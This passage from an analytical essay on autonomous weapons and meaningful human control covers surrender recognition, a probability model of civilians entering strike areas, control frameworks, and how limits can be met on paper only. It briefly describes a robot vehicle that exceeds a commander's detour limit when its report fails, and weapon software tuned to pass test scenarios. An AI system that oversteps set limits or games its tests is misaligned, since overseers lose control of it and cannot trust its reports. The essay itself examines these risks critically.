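Sparrow considers several ways of doing this for surrender. An army could require a person to approve every attack, but the weapon would be useless without a radio link and would no longer be autonomous. It could restrict the weapon to enemies who are firing at that moment, since they have clearly not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon was near, which they could lawfully do. States could also agree on an electronic surrender beacon. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could carry one, but insurgents probably would not, and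 a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender.

He thinks the most promising option is to confine the weapon to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises. A tank crew that surrenders typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. This option would still rule out many uses that armies want, especially against infantry in towns.

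Somebody still has to judge whether a situation is suitable, as Purves and colleagues could reply, but a person can do this before releasing the weapon, often with more time and information than a soldier has in a firefight. The plan fails if the situation changes after the release.

Sparrow therefore distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo is on a tight leash, although it may run for up to 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked that ship. An underwater drone that hunts all military vessels in a wide area is on a long leash, and nobody has checked the ship it attacks. Sparrow suggests that if such a drone cannot recognise surrender and its users know this, releasing it may come close to ordering that there be no survivors.

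### How limits on area and duration work

Limits on area and duration shorten the leash. Suppose civilians enter a district at random, at an average rate of λ people per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon can attack anywhere within A square kilometres, and t hours pass between the last human look and the end of its operation, the probability P that at least one civilian enters is:

P = 1 − e^(−λAt)

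The table uses a rate of 0.2, which means that one person enters each square kilometre every five hours on average.

| Area | Time since the last look | Civilians expected to enter | Chance that at least one enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 square kilometre | 6 hours | 1.2 | 70% |
| 25 square kilometres | 15 minutes | 1.25 | 71% |
| 25 square kilometres | 6 hours | 30 | Nearly 100% |

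Area and time matter equally because the formula multiplies them. To keep the chance of a civilian entering a 25-square-kilometre area at 5%, the weapon would have to finish within about 37 seconds. The number of weapons is also a multiplier. If an officer releases 20 of them, each into its own square kilometre for 15 minutes, the chance that a civilian enters at least one of the areas is 63%.

A time limit has to run from when somebody last looked, not from launch. If the officer's newest image is two hours old at launch, the chance for one square kilometre and 15 minutes of flight rises from 5% to 36%. A limit on flight time alone would not account for that increase.

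The model leaves out civilians who were already there. If the last look had a 10% chance of missing a family under a roof, the chance that a civilian is present at some point in the 15 minutes would be about 14%, and shortening the flight would do little to reduce it. The model also treats arrivals as independent and steady, but families travel together and a road fills up when a school lets out. The attack itself can change the rate, since explosions drive some people away and bring others to help the wounded.

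A person who enters the area will not necessarily be killed. If the weapon would hit one in every 100 people who enter, the largest and longest operation in the table would have a 26% chance of killing at least one of them. The rate at which people enter is often the hardest number to find, because there may be no count of who uses the district.

### Two accounts of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough time, enough understanding of a weapon and enough power over it for its attacks to count as their decisions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to turn it into design requirements for engineers, and propose two necessary conditions.

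They call one condition tracking. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change whenever the relevant facts or moral reasons changed. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and apply it to children near a target. In a wide range of circumstances, the system must report children if there are any and must not report them if there are none. As an example of failure, they describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it gave good results only until someone showed it a husky in snow.

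The other condition, tracing, requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person who designed or used it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of doctors that uses the framework, quotes the fuller requirement that the actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on that person's part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still responsible for deciding to drink. Similarly, before releasing a weapon, a commander must check whether it will let them act as they should, and its designers must make that check possible.

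Engineers can test part of the tracking condition by changing one feature of a scene at a time, such as by adding children or moving the launcher into snow, but they can't test whether they have chosen the right reasons for the weapon to respond to. The condition allows those reasons to come from commanders, designers or legislators, so two governments could accept it and still disagree about whether a weapon meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends.

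Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system, so the weapon alone does not have to respond to every moral reason. If it did, the argument about codifiability would apply again. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender could satisfy the condition if its users kept it away from people who might surrender.

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, make the required level of human control depend on the mission. They use a five-level scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey devised. At the highest level, a person deliberates about each target before starting an attack. At the second, software lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software proposes a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software attacks unless a person vetoes the attack in time. At the lowest, nobody is involved.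 If-then rules set the minimum level for each mission, according to what the weapon attacks, where and how.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the strictest forms of control unless states have agreed on an exception. A veto might be enough for a gun that protects an inhabited site from incoming missiles, but not for a drone looking for fighters in a town. The scheme's main strength is its strict default, because an army that wants less control has to win agreement first. The scheme's weakness is that a mission can fit the description of an exception and still be dangerous. In 2003, Patriot batteries were defending against missiles while friendly aircraft flew through the same airspace.

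### Giving control a score

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, turn control into a number. They cover only software that attacks computer systems, but the method could in principle apply to a drone. They give a weapon between 0 and 1 for each of five things and combine the results using weights:

| What they score | Weight |
|---|---|
| How well the state understands the weapon's behaviour | 0.25 |
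| How well it can predict the targets | 0.25 |
| Whether a person can stop the weapon | 0.30 |
| How much time there is to intervene | 0.10 |
| Whether outsiders can review records of what it did | 0.10 |

The pass mark depends on π, the probability that the target is civilian:

Pass mark = 0.7π + 0.28

For a target that is 85% likely to be civilian, the pass mark is 0.875. The authors say they chose the weights and the constant 0.28 as illustrations. All 11 real cyber operations they scored fell far short, and the highest score was 0.66.

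A weapon can have a passing total despite a serious weakness. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a weapon that gets 0.6 for the ability to stop it and perfect marks for everything else. It scores 0.88 and passes. Yet it is only slightly better than a weapon marked 0.5 for stopping, which means that the command to abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable. Nayak and colleagues therefore say that users must also check each mark separately.

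The only system that passed was an imaginary, well-governed defensive program, which they scored at 0.91. When they asked three copies of a language model to score it independently, all three scores fell between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. A deeper problem is that the formula can pass a weapon for use against a target that is certainly civilian. The pass mark for such a target is 0.98, so a weapon with perfect marks would pass. The law forbids attacking that target however well people control the weapon, so control and the lawfulness of the target need separate tests.

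### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong aim for military robots, because close supervision gives up the speed of an autonomous system and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. It proposes extending mission command to machines. Under mission command, a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves a subordinate to decide how to carry it out.

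Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander later approves. They regard the vehicle's decision as the initiative expected of a human soldier.

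Stopping would have endangered the wounded soldier, so going ahead was reasonable. With a weapon, going ahead is usually more dangerous than stopping. A munition that followed its target 7% beyond its permitted area might strike a street that nobody had checked, and approval afterwards could not undo any deaths. A commander's orders would therefore need to identify limits that the weapon may never relax. If the weapon loses contact, it should normally be allowed to do less.

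Hepworth and colleagues also say that their approach aims to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences, without trying to predict every action. That may be enough for choosing a route, but it is hard to reconcile with a duty to anticipate a weapon's effects unless the constraints permit only acceptable actions.

### Precise rules and open standards

"No more than one square kilometre and 15 minutes" is a precise rule. An officer can follow it, a programmer can build it into a weapon, and an investigator can check it against the flight record. The UN draft's wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is an open standard, so people have to work out what it requires in each case.

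A precise rule can fit the circumstances badly. Suppose one person enters each square kilometre of a desert every 500 hours, while 20 people an hour enter the same area around a market. Searching a square kilometre of desert for 20 minutes breaks the rule, although the chance that a civilian enters is below 0.1%. Searching the market area for ten minutes obeys it, although the chance is 96%. An open standard could allow the desert search and forbid the market search, but an officer who misjudged the market might learn of the mistake only from an investigation after people had died.

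Before an open legal standard can be programmed into a weapon, somebody has to choose a specific limit, such as the number of minutes after which the weapon stops searching. If the law doesn't set that number, a manufacturer or a military office will, perhaps without telling anyone outside.

Lawmakers could instead limit the danger, for instance by allowing at most a 5% chance that a civilian enters the area. Such a rule would suit both the desert and the market, but the user would have to estimate how many people pass through, and an officer in a hurry could apply the desert's figure to a farming district. A more reliable arrangement combines fixed maximums for area and duration with an open standard that can only make them stricter. The fixed maximums would forbid some harmless attacks in empty places, but others could check whether they had been followed.

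### Meeting a limit on paper only

A maximum age for intelligence would probably have kept the Minab school off the target list, but the limit has to differ between kinds of target. If 2% of buildings change their use each year, five-year-old information will be wrong for about 10% of them. A rocket launcher that moves every three hours on average has a 28% chance of moving within an hour.

Staff could satisfy an age limit by reapproving an old file and saving it with today's date. To prevent this, the database should calculate the age from the last observation of military activity at the site, so that reapproving the file cannot reset it.

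A minimum review time is even easier to meet without reviewing targets properly. If the rule requires ten minutes per target, a reviewer can open 15 files at once, spend an average of 40 seconds on each, and approve them all after ten minutes. A rule that made the reviewer record what the newest image and an independent source show would be harder to evade. A reviewer could still fill in the form without looking, but mixing in test files whose targets are known to be civilians could expose this.

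A hold-fire threshold, such as 95% certainty, is precise enough to program. But the manufacturer can change how the software calculates its scores so that more targets pass, while leaving the threshold at 95%. The threshold also doesn't limit how many times the weapon can examine a target, and each look adds another chance of error. Suppose a civilian truck has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold each time the weapon examines it. If the weapon examines the truck 100 times and fires the first time the score is high enough, the chance of an attack is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Successive video frames are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

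Checking the scores for calibration would expose the manufacturer's adjustment. The threshold should apply to the whole series of looks rather than to each one, so that the risk does not build up with repeated looks.

### Testing for ethical requirements

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to measure whether autonomous systems can follow ethical requirements. According to DARPA's public description, its contractors develop simulated environments that generate many variations of a military scenario, to measure how ethically difficult each variation is and how ready a given system is to handle it. DARPA says the programme aims to create a method of measurement and does not build weapons, so the description is not evidence that any weapon meets the requirements.

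A good scale of difficulty would help commanders decide where not to send a weapon, even if nobody could codify moral judgement. But the testers have to decide which action is right in each scenario, and experienced officers and lawyers disagree about the difficult ones. If six out of ten experts consider a strike excessive, a system's refusal to carry it out matches the majority view, but that does not prove the refusal was right. Manufacturers could also tune their software to the test scenarios, so the testers would need to keep some of them secret.

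### Checking a limit that software can remove

A drone that needs a person's approval before each attack and a drone that attacks without approval may be the same aircraft with one setting changed. An inspector examining both from outside would see no difference, and the owner could change the setting after the inspector left.

An army can detect unauthorised changes to its own weapons' software with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes with almost any alteration. Before a launch, the crew can compare the weapon's fingerprint with the one for the version that testers approved. The army can also build the weapon to accept new software only if two separate offices have signed it electronically. These measures would stop a local unit from quietly removing a limit, but not a government that controls both offices.

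A weapon's settings need the same protection as its program. In 2003, Patriot launchers were kept on standby as a safeguard, and a single order to make them ready removed it. A weapon should record every change to its limits and who made the change, and people outside the unit should be able to read the record.

Legitimate updates are also a problem, because test results may no longer apply after the recognition software changes. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1% of trials, testers need 299 realistic trials without a mistake. If the manufacturer updates the software every week, the army has to repeat the trials every week, show that each update could not affect targeting, or keep using the old version.

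Some limits are physical, and software can't remove them. A drone whose battery lasts 15 minutes can't search for six hours, and one with a single warhead can't make a second attack. A seeker that receives only radar signals can't look for people, whatever program it runs. These limits don't help a weapon distinguish a military truck from a civilian one. An owner can also fit a bigger battery, but that takes more work than changing a setting and leaves a physical change that an inspector can find.

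Enemies rarely let each other inspect their weapons during a war. A state can examine the battery, warhead and seeker of a captured drone, and perhaps its software, but it can't know which software the next drone will carry.
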